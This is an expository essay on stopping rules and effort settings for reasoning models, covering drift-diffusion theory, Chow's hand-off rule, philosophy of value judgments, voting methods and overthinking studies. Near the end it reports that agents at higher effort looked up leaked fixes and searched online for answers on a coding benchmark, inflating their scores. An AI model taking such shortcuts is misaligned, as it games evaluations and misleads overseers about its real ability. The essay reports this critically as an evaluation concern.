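As T grows, s²/T shrinks to zero and accuracy approaches Φ(m/d), the share of questions with positive drift. After a long enough wait, the noise no longer matters, and the decider is right exactly when the drift is positive. Bogacz and colleagues show that as long as the average drift is positive, no time limit or evidence threshold can achieve higher accuracy.

With m = 1.5 and d = s = 1, accuracy is 85.6% after one unit of time, 91.0% after four and 92.7% after sixteen. The ceiling is 93.3%, so the error floor is 6.7%. Going from one unit to four adds 5.4 percentage points, but waiting beyond sixteen can add no more than 0.6.

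The floor changes the calculation for queries where a mistake is serious. With an L of 1,000, the loss from errors averages at least 67 units per query, compared with a total of 4.3 in the ideal model. After the first few units of waiting, the operator can reduce this loss much more by finding the questions the system is likely to get wrong and sending them elsewhere than by waiting longer.

### Handing the question over

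Chow's rule determines when a system should hand a case to a person instead of answering. C. K. Chow devised it for machines that read printed characters, which could reject an unclear character and leave it to a person. If an error causes a loss of E and a hand-off causes a loss of H, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by E, is less than H. This means its confidence must be above 1 − H/E.

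Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and passing the question to a pharmacist carries a loss of 5. The system should then answer only if it is more than 95% confident. At 97% confidence, answering has an expected loss of 3, which is less than 5. At 90%, the expected loss is 10, so the pharmacist should take the question.

The hand-off cost has to include the delay and the pharmacist's own mistakes. If the pharmacist is wrong 2% of the time, the hand-off costs 7, and the system should answer only when it is more than 93% confident. At three in the morning, with no pharmacist on duty, the hand-off might cost 40, and the system should answer when it is more than 60% confident. A system that chooses between two answers is always at least 50% confident in one of them, so it should never hand over a question when the hand-off costs more than half as much as an error.

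Chow's rule can greatly reduce the damage from the error floor. Suppose the spread of drifts is the same and the system has run long enough to measure how strongly the evidence favours one answer. With m = 1.5 and d = 1, an apparent drift of size u points to the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3u)). This probability passes 95% when u is about 0.98.

Under the rule, the system hands over about 30% of the questions and answers the rest, getting fewer than 1% of those wrong. Excluding waiting time, the expected cost is 2.1 per question, compared with 6.7 if it answered everything and 5 if it handed everything over.

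This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. A system that treats all strong evidence as reliable would be most confident on the questions with strongly negative drift. To use the formula for confidence above, the operator has to know m and d, which requires testing the system on questions with known answers and counting how often strong evidence points the wrong way. Even then, the system gets 0.65% of all questions wrong, because on these the misleading evidence is as strong as good evidence would be.

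### Who says how bad a mistake is?

An engineer can measure drift, noise and error rates, but can't determine L by measuring the system. L is how bad muscle damage is compared with a minute's wait, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that ethical judgments are part of scientific method itself, not just of choosing what to study. The argument has four steps:

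1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgments as scientists. Rudner compares the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The drug claim requires far more confidence because a mistake could kill people. In the terms used here, L is much larger for the drug, so the threshold should be higher.

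The usual objection is to the first step. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and those who have to act can combine that probability with their own values. Jeffrey also argued that no single decision to accept a hypothesis could serve everyone. A doctor deciding whether to give a batch of polio vaccine to a child needs more assurance that it is safe than a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey.

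Jeffrey's second point is a strong argument against a single threshold for every user. The same statement about clarithromycin needs more checking when it goes to the man with six other medicines than when it goes to a student revising for an exam.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that to state that the probability is 0.9, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.9, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. This reply is weaker than his original argument, because a person can be 90% confident of rain without accepting a second hypothesis about their own confidence.

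Steele, in the later paper *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's version of the argument but defends its conclusion, partly by considering how scientists have to communicate their results. An adviser can rarely pass on a full set of probabilities. A chatbot, for example, has to write that an interaction is "possible" or "likely", and if its estimate is near the borderline, the better word depends on whether a false alarm or false reassurance would do more harm.

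Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the consequences of their mistakes, and can't pass this duty on to the people they advise. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist requires, but doesn't allow a scientist to reject a result because it is unwelcome.

Many of the judgments also come long before anyone can state a probability. In an earlier paper, Douglas discussed a study of the chemical dioxin in which groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. A policymaker who receives only the final probability can't undo the decisions about borderline slides.

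Reasoning models raise a further difficulty for Jeffrey's division of labour, because the probability takes time to compute. The chatbot's estimate of the chance that it has missed an interaction might be 20% after 3 seconds and 2% after 90. Even if it reports its estimate accurately and recommends nothing, someone has already decided whether to stop at 3 seconds or 90, and the right time to stop depends on L.

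A service could partly restore the division by showing the man the 20% and offering to continue. He could then apply his own values to the choice, as Jeffrey wanted, but he would need to know what a missed interaction might do to him.

### When someone else bears the error

If the man asks about his own medicines, he both waits for the answer and suffers from any mistake, so he might reasonably accept a small extra risk to save a minute. If a nurse asks the same question for a patient, the nurse saves the minute but the patient bears the risk. Steele's defence of Rudner also draws on the difference between private and public decisions, which matters here because a person is entitled to be careless with their own health in ways that they aren't with someone else's.

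The formula for expected cost gives the right threshold only if whoever sets L counts everyone's losses. Suppose the true L is 1,000, but the company that sets the threshold bears only a tenth of the harm, through complaints and lost customers, so it acts as if L were 100. Each query then takes 1.2 units less, and errors become ten times as common. The company's own expected cost falls, but the total expected cost rises from 4.3 to 7.8 units.

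Counting everyone's losses may still not settle the matter. At ten seconds per unit, the lower threshold saves each user 12 seconds and causes one extra error in about every 210 queries. For each extra error, then, about 210 people save a total of 42 minutes. On the expected-cost view, the lower threshold is worthwhile if the error is less bad than a 42-minute wait.

Some philosophers reject adding up many people's small losses to outweigh a serious harm to one person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that the rescuers should not wait for the match to end, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss is nearly as serious as the technician's suffering.

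If that is right, a million users' saved seconds can't justify an avoidable serious injury to one of them. But the technician is a known person in certain pain, whereas a faster chatbot exposes every user to a small risk. Each of them might accept that risk in advance for quicker answers, as people do when they drive to the shops. The nurse's patient has a stronger complaint, because the patient bears the risk without saving any time and probably without knowing that anyone made the choice.

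Caution can also harm third parties. *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (Cooper, Levy and De Sa, 2021) gives the example of the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s. To protect others, health authorities quarantined anyone who might have had even remote contact with the disease, depriving them of their liberty. Critics later calculated that the authorities could have quarantined 66% fewer people and still prevented a pandemic.

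Public institutions already make such choices openly. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts set filing deadlines and can exclude relevant evidence if hearing it would cause too much delay. They also compare the Food and Drug Administration, which typically requires several phases of clinical trials before it approves a drug, with the road safety agency, which relies mainly on recalling faulty cars after they are on sale. Patients and drivers can look up these rules and object to them. The man with the antibiotic can't do either if a chatbot's default settings imply a value of L without stating it.

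## Rules that stop a model once it has enough evidence

Wald's theorem assumes that observations are independent and equally informative. Reasoning models come closest to meeting these assumptions when an operator asks the same question several times and counts the final answers.

### Voting until one answer is far enough ahead

Language models choose each token partly at random, so two runs on the same question can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. In a method called self-consistency, the operator runs the model on the question a fixed number of times, often 40 or 64, and returns the most common answer. This usually improves accuracy, but 40 runs use 40 times as much compute as one, and most of them are unnecessary if the first few agree.

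*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's sequential test to end the vote early. Its program, ConSol, considers only the two most common final answers from separate runs. It tests the hypothesis that the two answers are equally likely against the hypothesis that the leader gets 50.01% of the votes that go to either of them. Each vote for the leader therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.0002, and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.9998.

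ConSol returns the leading answer once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the accepted chance of declaring a winner when there is none and β is the accepted chance of missing a real one. Clinical trials typically keep both small. Lee and colleagues kept α at 0.05 but raised β to almost 0.95, which lowers the threshold to about 1.0005. A lead of two votes gives a ratio of 1.0004 and a lead of three gives 1.0006, so the test stops when one answer is three votes ahead. On one competition problem, a variant of the test needed 63 runs to reach a three-vote lead, with nine votes for the leading answer and six for each of its closest rivals.

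With these settings, the 5% error rate is no longer reliable. If two answers are equally common, one will eventually lead by three votes, after an average of nine votes for the two combined, and ConSol will return it. If one answer is twice as common as the other, the coin formula gives an 11.1% chance that the less common one reaches a three-vote lead first.

The savings were still large. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems.

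| Questions and model | Accuracy with 40 votes | Accuracy with ConSol | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini at low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

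Using three runs instead of 40 would save 92.5% of the tokens, so savings of about 85% mean that the first few runs agreed on most questions. The ten-point gain in the first row is three problems out of 30, which could easily be luck.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always shorten the wait. An operator with enough hardware can do all 40 runs at once and wait only for the slowest. ConSol does two or three runs at a time, and each batch must finish before it can check whether more are needed.

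### Using what earlier questions reveal

A three-vote lead is convincing on some questions and weak on others. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) worked out how large the lead should be if the operator knows how the model's answers usually divide. For example, an operator might know from past questions that the most common answer tends to get 90% of the votes, without knowing which answer that will be on a new question.

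With only two possible answers, the best rule is to stop when the lead reaches

log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up to a whole number. Here p is the share of votes that the commonest answer gets in the long run, and δ is the accepted chance of picking the other one. With δ at 5% and p at two thirds, the lead has to be five, as with the weighted coins. If p is 90%, a lead of two is enough, and if p is 55%, the lead has to be 15.

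The calculation becomes slow with more answers, because the program has to consider every way of matching the answers it has seen to the shares it expects, and the number of ways grows factorially. Huang and colleagues therefore keep only three counts: votes for the most common answer, the second most common, and all others combined. They prove that when the operator knows the true shares, this shortcut needs no more samples than the full calculation as the required confidence approaches 100%.

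In a simulation with eight answers, the most common answer had half the votes and the second most common had a fifth. When the required confidence was 95%, the shortcut needed an average of 12.4 samples and the full calculation needed 12.1. An earlier adaptive rule, which used no information about past questions, needed 24.6 and identified the most common answer 99.5% of the time, although the operator had asked for only 95%.

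The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test, where the program had to estimate the typical shares from other questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it used 22% to 32% fewer samples than the earlier rule at a required confidence of 99%. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point for all three models.

For two of the models, the program stopped after one answer on every question when the required confidence was 95%, because a single answer matched the model's most common answer more than 95% of the time on average. But after one run, every question has one answer with one vote, so the rule gives the same result for all of them. A rare medical question on which the model's answers are evenly split would also get only one run.

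### What a vote can't correct

These rules estimate which answer the model gives most often, which may not be the right one. On CommonsenseQA, the models' most common answer was right 87.6% of the time, so even unlimited voting would leave an error rate of 12.4%. In 5.7% of cases, the right answer was the second most common.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the chatbot misses the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin in 70% of its runs. A single run warns the man 30% of the time, but a vote that continues until one answer leads by five warns him only 1.4% of the time. When the vote gives the wrong answer, the five-vote lead also makes that answer look well supported.

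The operator could instead pass on every warning that appears in at least one of three runs. The man would then get the simvastatin warning 66% of the time, but he would also get more false alarms. That is a sensible trade if a missed interaction is far worse than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Lee and colleagues tested ConSol on short answers and multiple-choice questions. To use it on a reply about six medicines, the operator would have to split the reply into six yes-or-no questions and hold a vote on each.

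### Stop now or carry on?

A chatbot usually runs once per question, so the operator has to decide whether to interrupt a single chain of reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) describes this decision with two probabilities. The commitment is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it answered now. The verdict is the probability that its answer will be correct if it keeps reasoning until it finishes or runs out of tokens. Stopping improves accuracy when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

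Many stopping methods train a small program to predict only whether the final answer will be right, based on the model's internal state. Suppose two reasoning chains each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but if stopped now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 25%. The operator should stop the first and let the second continue, but can't use the forecast to distinguish them because it is 50% for both.

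Watching the forecast over time doesn't help either, because the expected change in an accurate forecast is always zero, whether further reasoning helps or hurts. A forecaster who expected to give a lower probability in a minute would give it now. An accurate forecast therefore already includes the risk that the model will reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected change is always zero a martingale.

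The commitment can trend predictably because it concerns a different answer at each moment. Zhou and colleagues prove that the verdict minus the commitment at any moment equals the expected change in the commitment from then until the end.

Stopping can also be right when the verdict is higher than the commitment, because the gain may not justify the wait. Suppose the commitment is 90% and the verdict is 92%. If an error is as bad as waiting 100 seconds, the extra two percentage points justify waiting up to two seconds. If an error is as bad as waiting a day, they justify waiting almost half an hour.

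### How often reasoning loses a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning so far, ended the copy there and asked the model for an answer, while the original chain continued. In 379 chains, the model gave a correct answer at a checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens. The researchers ran four new continuations from the first such checkpoint in each of these chains, whether or not the original chain went on to reach a correct final answer.

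The answer was correct at all 379 points, so continuing caused every wrong final answer. It lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, new continuations kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. Overthinking was therefore rare overall but common on a few problems.

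A second experiment shows how a rule that reads only the current answer can go wrong. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it continued reasoning, almost the same as without the false correction.

Graphs that show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer may not contradict these results, because many of them average over only the chains still running at each length. Chains on easy questions finish early and are usually correct, so the chains that remain are increasingly those on hard questions. Similarly, students who stay until the end of an exam may get lower marks than those who leave early, even though the extra time didn't hurt them.

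Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. The chains that kept running gained 8.5 points, but the removal of chains that had finished lowered the average by 16.8. In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, every such fall was caused by the change in which chains remained. The theory of Fudenberg and colleagues predicts this pattern for slow decisions.

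To find out how much a perfect rule could gain, the researchers used the answer key to stop each chain at its best checkpoint. This saved 39% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The models were tested on 110 and 80 chains, respectively, so each gain amounts to two extra correct answers.

Realistic rules did worse. None of the 44 versions tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when two successive checkpoints gave the same answer saved 42% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. That is about one extra wrong answer for every eight or nine questions, which might be acceptable for a trivia service but probably not for a pharmacy chatbot.

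### The dispute over harmful overthinking

Guan, Li and colleagues reported much larger losses in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026). They ran six reasoning models 16 times on each of 963 questions, cut every chain at intervals of roughly 256 tokens, and generated 16 answers at each cut. On average, accuracy at the end of a chain was 9.03 points lower than at its best cut.

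The two studies had similar results in mathematics. On MATH-500, Guan and colleagues found a loss of only 1.83 points, close to what Zhou and colleagues gained with the answer key. The losses were much larger on programming problems (12.42 points) and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond (16.98 points). Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results can't rule out more harmful overthinking in other subjects.

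But part of the larger figure comes from how it was measured. Suppose a chain has exactly a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 cuts, so further reasoning neither helps nor hurts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will show an accuracy of about 73% on average, by luck. Comparing that cut with the end of the chain would suggest a loss of 23 points where there was none. Luck can raise the best cut's accuracy only a little on MATH-500, where the models were right almost 95% of the time, but much more on the science questions, where they were right 63% of the time.

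Guan and colleagues found that the measured loss fell as the number of answers per cut rose, from 11.07 points with four answers to 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with 16. It was still falling at 16, so the true loss is probably lower. Researchers could remove most of this bias by using half of the answers to find the best cut and the other half to measure its accuracy.

They also used the answer key to choose one token cap for each question and applied it to all 16 chains. Each possible cap was scored on 256 answers, so luck affected this result less than the earlier one. The best caps gave about 76% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for full reasoning. A perfect choice of caps would therefore gain roughly four points, which suggests that overthinking does lower accuracy, but by less than nine points.

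The same calculations show how much a flexible rule could save in principle. An operator who chooses perfectly between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question still needs 71.4% of the usual token budget to match the accuracy of full reasoning. Perfect caps for each question reduce that to 35.0%, and perfect stopping points for each chain reduce it to 14.2%, though lucky peaks lower this last figure too. Three published methods, one of each kind, all fell short of these limits.

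Other work mainly measures wasted tokens. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked at responses that ended correctly and found that more than half contained further steps after the correct answer first appeared. The extra steps made these answers slower and more expensive, but not wrong. Guan and colleagues even found the most waste and the least harm on the same benchmark, MATH-500, where 78.8% of the reasoning came after the best cut.

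In the same paper, Huang, Xia and colleagues argue that models already contain a usable signal of when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it. They tested a search that extends several chains of reasoning in parallel and keeps those the model gives the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, searching with four chains raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. The model can therefore produce shorter and better chains, but this result doesn't show that interrupting an ordinary chain would have helped. Running four chains to get one short response may also take more computation overall.

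### An error level that isn't an error rate

Most stopping rules use a threshold tuned on sample questions, and the best threshold changes with the model and the type of question. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) proposed a rule that needs no tuning. The rule uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that one can check any number of times without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

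The rule works as follows:

1. At each paragraph break, the system makes the model give a short interim answer.
2. It counts how many times in a row the answer has been the same, up to eight, and compares a smoothed version of this count with its own slow-moving average.
3. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the count will be above its average. The gambler's money grows when this happens and shrinks when it doesn't.
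4. When the money reaches 1/α, the system stops and returns the current answer. With α at 0.1, the gambler needs ten units.

A second gambler bets that the count will fall. If that gambler reaches the target first, the system abstains and passes the question to a fallback.

If the count has no tendency to rise above its average, the first gambler can't expect to make money. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality (1939). This bound holds for the whole chain, however many times the system checks.

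The guarantee therefore limits false alarms about the count but not wrong answers, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer also produces a rising count. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they measured on three models and four sets of mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, 26% of all chains stopped on a wrong answer when the full run would have ended with the right one. With α at 0.01, the figure was 13%, far above the 1% a deployer might expect from that setting.

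The condition behind the guarantee also fails in practice, because models tend to settle on an answer as they reason and the count usually rises. A weaker bound on the probability of a false alarm still applies, equal to α times the gambler's average final wealth. That average ranged from 158 to 1,118 units across the 12 combinations of model and problem set. Even with α at 0.01, the bound is above 1 in every combination, which makes it uninformative.

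The rule can still be useful as a control that works the same way for every model. With half the usual tokens and no option to abstain, it reached 56.7% accuracy, while the best competing rule reached 54.5% after tuning on 50 examples. Tuned thresholds also did considerably worse on a different model or problem set. But full reasoning reached 72.6%, so halving the tokens lowered accuracy by about 16 points. For applications with a strict limit on wrong answers, Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step, which again requires sample questions.

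### Drift and diffusion inside the model

The rules so far use answers as evidence. A more literal application of the accumulator theory would be to look for drift and noise in the model's internal activity. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) describe reasoning as a drift-diffusion system of this kind in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*.

Researchers recorded hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight models. A hidden state can contain thousands of numbers, so they compressed each one to 40, which kept about half of the variation. They then fitted equations in which the state moves by a predictable amount plus random noise, and occasionally switches between four regimes with different patterns of movement. On new chains, the equations explained 68% of the variance in the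 next state, compared with 51% for a single linear equation.

Carson and Reisizadeh's equations resemble the drift-diffusion model of decisions mostly in name. In their equations, drift is any predictable movement of the hidden state, whether or not it is towards the correct answer, and there is no threshold. They fitted the equations to describe how the state changes, without trying to predict the answers.

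One of their tests even counts against the simple decision model found in textbooks. When they made the drift constant within each regime, as that model does, the share of variance explained fell from 74% to 35%, the worst result of any version they tried.

In another experiment, closer to a decision, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models and tracked the probability that each assigned to a false claim. The probability tended to end near 0 or 1, and their equations predicted which in 88% of cases for one model and 85% for the other. This only partly resembles evidence reaching one of two bounds, because the probability often jumped straight after the researchers inserted new text, and the chains ran for about 50 sentences instead of stopping at a bound. The models also predate the current kind of reasoning model. The study is good evidence that hidden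 states move in partly predictable ways, but it gives no reason to expect the threshold formulas to predict a model's accuracy.

### Where the accumulator analogy breaks

The analogy fits voting best because separate runs on the same question are independent once the question and the settings are fixed. With two possible answers, the best stopping rule is the same as in the coin game, which is to stop once one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. Single chains also roughly follow the theory. Chains on easy questions tend to finish sooner, accuracy usually rises and then levels off, and the longest chains are the least accurate.

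The formulas fail within a chain because each step depends on the steps before it. Five identical interim answers in a row are much weaker evidence than five matching answers from separate runs, because the model may have carried one early mistake forward. Zhou and colleagues tested a vote among the eight checkpoints of a single chain. For the smaller model, the vote was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the final answer alone. The vote gave the early checkpoints as much weight as the last one, even though their answers were based on less of the reasoning.

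Separate runs avoid this problem, but they all use the same weights, so a gap in what the model learned about simvastatin will affect every run. Agreement among 40 runs shows an operator that the model answers consistently, but it may be very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

A threshold also needs a confidence figure that matches how often the model is right. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the program that forecast the verdict for the smaller model was off by about 14 percentage points on average. Suppose a chatbot reports 97% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 85% of them. With the losses used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, the chatbot would answer these questions itself, at an actual expected loss of 15 each, instead of handing them to a pharmacist at a loss of 5 each.

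To show with 95% confidence that a stopping rule gives wrong answers less than 1% of the time, the operator needs to test it on about 300 questions with known answers and find no errors. The test questions also have to resemble the ones that matter, since 300 correct answers about opening hours would not show how often the rule gives wrong answers about drug interactions.

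## What effort settings do to accuracy, time and cost

Most operators pick one of the provider's effort levels instead of writing their own stopping rule. The provider's training has already determined how the model behaves at each level.

### How a model learns to think for longer

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) describes how the developers of several open models gave them more than one effort level. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of its V4 model with different length penalties, then trained a single model to imitate them. Moonshot AI reduced Kimi K3's reward in training whenever the model exceeded a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model a number for the effort level and penalized it for every token it wrote. The setting in Alibaba's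 Qwen3 is closer to a plain token cap, because software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches the budget.

None of these methods sets how confident the model must be before it answers. Suppose that in training the model earns one point for a correct answer and loses a hundredth of a point for every 1,000 tokens it uses. It then scores best if it continues only while another 1,000 tokens would raise its chance of being right by more than one percentage point. When more reasoning wouldn't help, it should answer immediately, even if it is only 40% confident. If the developer cuts the penalty to a thousandth of a point, the model will reason for longer on most questions, but it will still answer some of them at 40% confidence.

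A price per token resembles L, the longest wait worth accepting to avoid one error. In this example, a wrong answer counts as much as 100,000 tokens. But the developer sets one price for each effort level, so a wrong answer counts the same whether the question is about a crossword clue or a drug interaction.

Sun and colleagues point out that because these methods mostly reward a certain length, they don't guarantee that a higher level will solve every problem a lower level solves.

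### A ceiling or a multiplier?

An effort level could cap the number of tokens a model uses on a question. Easy questions would then cost the same at every level, because the model would finish them long before reaching the cap, and only hard questions would run longer at higher levels. Alternatively, a level could multiply the tokens used on every question, even easy ones. A pharmacy chain would much prefer a cap, because it could set its chatbot to the highest level as a precaution and still give quick, cheap answers to customers asking about opening hours.

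In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) conclude that training fixes how much a model reasons about each problem and that the effort setting only limits the total. They gave two gpt-oss models six kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about cause and effect, at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average number of reasoning tokens was almost the same at all three levels. On longer tasks, it varied somewhat more with effort, but far less than it varied between tasks. The models also wrote more on the tasks that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89 at every effort level.

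Most of the problems were easy, which weakens this evidence. A model that needs a few dozen tokens for a sum has little more to do at high effort, so the experiment can't show what happens on long tasks. It also covers only one family of models, from 2025.

Sun and colleagues tested newer models on harder work and found that the effort setting acted much more like a multiplier than a ceiling. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level, so extra effort couldn't have improved its success rate. If the setting were only a ceiling, each task would have cost about the same at every level. Instead, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

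The size of the increase varies, though. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from low effort to xhigh, the level above high, multiplied its cost on tasks it always solved by 2.5 on one benchmark and by 4.5 on another. Operators of current models can therefore expect to pay more for easy questions at higher effort, but they can't tell how much more from the level's name.

Even an explicit token ceiling may not limit how many tokens a model uses. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for four older reasoning models, through a service that forwards requests to different providers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the ceilings, and its average use rose only from 437 to 620 tokens as the ceiling rose eightfold. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 tokens at all three settings because the service converted the ceilings into effort levels. DeepSeek-R1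 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79% of its replies.

### Gains and losses in eight models

Sun and colleagues tested eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model answered 30 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition and the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Each also worked as an agent on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. An agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, so one task can take dozens of calls to the model.

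The table shows the accuracy of four of the models at their lowest reasoning level and the highest level tested. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark that stops agents from looking up the answers.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% to 96.7% | 81.8% to 90.0% | 49.4% to 70.8% | 47.7% to 56.8% |
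| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% to 99.7% | 91.0% to 93.1% | 76.4% to 82.0% | 59.1% to 59.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% to 90.7% | 84.2% to 94.3% | 77.5% to 73.0% | 54.5% to 70.5% |
| Inkling | 77.7% to 94.3% | 65.3% to 87.9% | 31.5% to 37.1% | 25.0% to 54.5% |

More effort usually raised the average score, often by a lot. But each average combines tasks the model gained with tasks it lost. When Inkling moved from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it solved 21 new questions but failed all four attempts on five it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some task at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

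Luck could explain many of these losses. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per effort level because of the expense. A model that solves a task half the time at every effort level has a one-in-four chance of succeeding at low effort and failing at high effort. If gains and losses were equally likely, 13 changed results would split eight to five or more unevenly 58% of the time.

As a check, Sun and colleagues used DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four published runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven when moving from high to xhigh. But they acknowledge that such losses occur about as often as expected by chance, and they don't claim that higher effort makes any particular task harder.

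Losses due to chance still matter to someone who gets only one reply. The man with the antibiotic can't assume that a chatbot at its highest effort setting will give him every warning it would have given at a lower one.

### Where the money and time go

At higher effort, an agent costs more because it reasons more at each step and takes more steps, and at each step the model must process the growing record of everything so far. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input charges alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

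Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting, so running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. A model that doesn't plan may have to work by trial and error.

Sun and colleagues also estimated the cost of waiting, using the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. This raised the cost of the $1.24 repair to $4.62, with about $3.38 added for six minutes of somebody's time. Waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the combined cost in their agentic comparisons. The estimate assumes that the person does nothing else while waiting, which is often untrue of programmers but plausible for a customer at a pharmacy counter.

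### Different behaviour at higher effort

Higher effort also changed how the agents approached their tasks. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contained the fix the agent had to write. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

The researchers then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its rate at low effort, so its apparent gain from extra reasoning on these 44 tasks disappeared. All eight models did worse at their highest effort setting when they couldn't look up the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find solutions online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions stopped every attempt.

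Looking things up can be useful, as when a chatbot checks a reference work on drug interactions. But the model's tendency to use a shortcut depended strongly on the effort setting. Someone who tested it at low effort would have seen this behaviour in about one task in six, and might then have released it at a setting where it occurred in three out of four. A safety test at one effort level is therefore weak evidence about behaviour at another.

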